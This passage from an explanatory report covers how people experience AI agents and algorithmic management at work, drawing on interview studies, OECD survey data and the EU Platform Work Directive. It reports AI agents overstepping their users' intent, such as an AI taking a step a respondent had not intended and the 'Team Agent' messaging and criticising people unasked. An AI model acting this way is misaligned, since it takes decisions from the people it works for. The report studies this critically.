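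Participants disagreed about whether an AI should offer help before anyone asked or wait. One respondent described having to do "damage control" after an AI took a step the respondent hadn't intended to take. One interviewee's worst case was an AI that made decisions the interviewee should have made and left them responsible for the consequences.

This disagreement may be milder than it sounds. Choudhuri and colleagues called a quality of an AI contested if clearly more than a tenth of respondents thought it unimportant or harmful, so most respondents may still have wanted a contested quality. The sample is also unusual. About 70 per cent of respondents used AI several times a day, all of them worked for a company that sells it, and only about one in ten of those invited responded.

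### Working with an agent that takes the initiative

In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people who had used such an AI for between a week and five months. A large technology company had added the AI, called "Team Agent", to the group chats and shared documents of more than 20 teams. It could answer questions, and it could also file bug reports, schedule meetings and message people without being asked.

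Some of them resented being managed by the agent. One said that people "don't really like getting told what to do by an agent". Others wanted it to push back more. A manager thought an agent could usefully point out a manager's bad behaviour in the team chat if nobody else dared to.

Several participants compared Team Agent to a new employee, who gets easy tasks first and more freedom after doing them well, but Team Agent had that freedom from the first day. "It hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space," said one participant, who also felt that the company had "thrust" the agent on the team. People who had helped decide how to use the agent were more patient with its mistakes.

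A team can control an agent's settings without its members feeling in control. Team Agent could send private messages only to people on a team-approved list, which an administrator configured. Yet one participant couldn't remember anyone on the team agreeing to receive the messages. For this person, having the administrator choose was no more of a safeguard than having the company choose would have been.

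The agent also changed how people treated one another. When it replied to a request for help, colleagues assumed someone was dealing with the problem and stayed silent, even if the reply was useless. It privately criticised the tone of people's messages, including a sarcastic joke it had taken seriously. Some participants moved sensitive conversations to chats the agent couldn't read.

Qadri and colleagues chose interviewees with a wide range of opinions, so the interviews can't show how common each opinion was. Some complaints may have been more about poor work than initiative. For example, Team Agent tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs, which would also be annoying if a human colleague did it.

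People who work with several AI agents at once have to decide their own role. For *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters of Multi-Agent Generative AI Tools*, Naik, Toombs and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 Microsoft employees who built and used tools in which agents pass work to one another. The employees compared the agents to a project team, the trades on a building site, the front and back offices of a business, and a personal shopper who deals with many shops.

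In most of these comparisons, the human is a client who sets the goal and can reject the result, but leaves the agents to divide the work among themselves. Some participants accepted this because it allowed more flexibility and creativity. Others preferred to break the task into parts themselves, because one agent's mistake could feed into the next agent's work, and agents sometimes got stuck in pointless loops. Participants saw a need for checkpoints where a person steps in. They could build these because they were developing the tools, but a loan officer using a finished product may have to do without them.

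### Software that manages people

*Algorithmic management* is the use of software to do some or all of a manager's job, such as assigning and timing tasks or rating workers. It reverses the master-slave model for workers because the software directs them.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an international body of mostly rich countries, has measured how widespread this is. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) draws on a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. The table gives the share whose firms had each kind of tool:

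| | Any tool | Tools that instruct workers | Tools that monitor workers | Tools that evaluate workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | about 90% | about 90% | about 90% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

The survey counted 15 uses, from allocating shifts to tracking a worker's location or analysing the tone of phone calls. A firm counts as having algorithmic management even if it only records working hours by computer, and the software doesn't have to involve AI, so the high figures don't mean that software directs 90 per cent of American workers. But more than three-quarters of the American managers said their firms had at least ten of the 15 uses.

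Across all six countries, 14 per cent of firms used software to sanction poor performance, compared with 23 per cent that used it to reward good performance.

Of the managers who used these tools, 60 per cent said their decisions had improved. They said they had more information and autonomy and could decide faster. The same software can thus increase a manager's autonomy while reducing that of the people she manages, though the OECD didn't survey those people.

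Nearly two-thirds of the managers also had at least one concern about the tools. The most common, reported by 28 per cent, was that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision, and 27 per cent said that people couldn't follow the software's logic. A manager who can't tell why the software gave someone a low rating has little basis for changing it, even if she is allowed to.

### Who holds the four rights

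App-based work gives software more of the four rights than most offices do. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) write in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that companies like Uber and Deliveroo use algorithms to hire and fire workers, assign tasks and set pay. About 43 million people in the European Union work through apps, in jobs that now include cleaning, care and translation as well as driving and delivery.

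In meal delivery, the company sets the goal, which might be to deliver food quickly at low cost. The software divides the work by choosing which courier gets each order. It also decides many individual cases, such as what a trip pays and whether to close the account of a courier with low ratings. The company keeps the right to overrule the software by reopening the account or changing the rules.

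A courier may be free to decline an order, but she can't choose who gets it or what it pays, and the software may count refusals against her. She chooses her own route unless the app sets that too.

The company keeps formal authority because it gave the software these rights, but the software has real authority over any individual cases that nobody examines. An office worker who gets an impossible shift can ask her manager to change it, but a courier whose account closes overnight may not be able to reach anyone who can reopen it.

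### When workers prefer the software

Some workers prefer to get their tasks from software. In the field experiment at an Alibaba warehouse, workers considered their lists fairer when an algorithm assigned them than when a person did. The participants who built Lego models with a robot liked it best when the robot assigned all the jobs, which spared them the planning.

Some users of Team Agent also welcomed its direction. One was glad it had sent a private message pointing out that their work had drifted from the team's plan. Another praised it for nudging two people who were dominating a 1,500-person channel to continue in a side thread, which a colleague might have found awkward to do.

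In each of these cases, the software replaced something people disliked, such as possible favouritism, tedious planning or an uncomfortable conversation. None of these cases involved pay or dismissal. A courier might prefer an algorithm to a dispatcher who gives friends the best orders, but still object if the same algorithm closed her account.

Managers in the United States commonly told the OECD that software that manages workers reduced bias in decisions, whereas those in Europe and Japan were more likely to report that it had no effect or increased bias.

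### What people can't report

Managers who say that software has improved their decisions usually don't know what would have happened without it. A shop manager sees the rota that the software produced, but not the one she would have written, or how many customers would have waited under it. The OECD's figure of 60 per cent therefore measures managers' confidence in the tools, not the tools' effect on performance. The surveys of AI colleagues have the same limit, and Choudhuri and colleagues say that theirs concerns stated preferences.

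Surveys of workers could underestimate how much software manages them, because workers can't report a loss of control that they haven't noticed. If a supermarket's software ranks employees and offers the best shifts to those at the top, a cashier may think that her supervisor decides her hours, and say so in a survey. UNI Europa's *Algorithmic management*, which presents a survey of about 1,400 European workers by a trade union federation and a German political foundation, describes one in three workers as "left in the dark". Surveys of managers may miss less of the software, but managers have reason to think well of tools they rely on.

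Even workers who know about the software may not answer frankly. Shao and colleagues note that some of their respondents may have held back because they feared for their jobs or thought someone was monitoring them.

### What the Platform Work Directive requires

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, is meant to give people who work through apps some protection against automated management. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026), it gives them the right to be informed about the automated systems that affect them, to have a human review significant decisions, and to contest decisions about their working conditions.

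The Directive requires a human to make the most serious decisions, those to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, rather than only review them afterwards. Platforms must also have enough trained staff to oversee the software, give them the authority to override it, and protect them from dismissal for doing so. At least every two years, they must evaluate how their automated decisions affect workers.

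These rules transfer the authority to decide dismissals from software to people and strengthen the right to overrule. They leave the division of work largely unchanged. The software may still choose which courier gets an order, and couriers gain no say in that choice, though they will be entitled to know more about how the software makes it.

Human review may also change less than the rules intend. An employee who has to process 200 suspensions a day will probably approve nearly all of them, much as German banks followed the Schufa score. The protection from dismissal removes one reason to approve them, fear of punishment, which also discourages doctors from going against NarxCare's advice.

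The Directive covers platform work only, so it doesn't help bank or warehouse employees whose employers use similar software. Germany had no plans to extend the rules, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026).

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, and most missed it. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted three countries that had passed the necessary laws: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. About half of the other 24 were debating bills. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers* (Stawiska, 2026) put the final number at four. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which Haász (2026) lists with the other three in a Hungarian news report, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét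 szolgáló uniós előírásoknak*.

Germany was drafting its law in May, and France was still drafting its own in December. The Czech Republic had published a draft, and Szabová (2026), in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, expected its main provisions to apply from 1 January 2027. Trade unions warned that some governments planned to use the occasion to weaken existing labour laws.

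The delay matters because workers generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has made it national law. A courier in Milan may be able to insist that a human decide whether to close her account, while a courier in Berlin has to rely on older rules, such as European data protection law.
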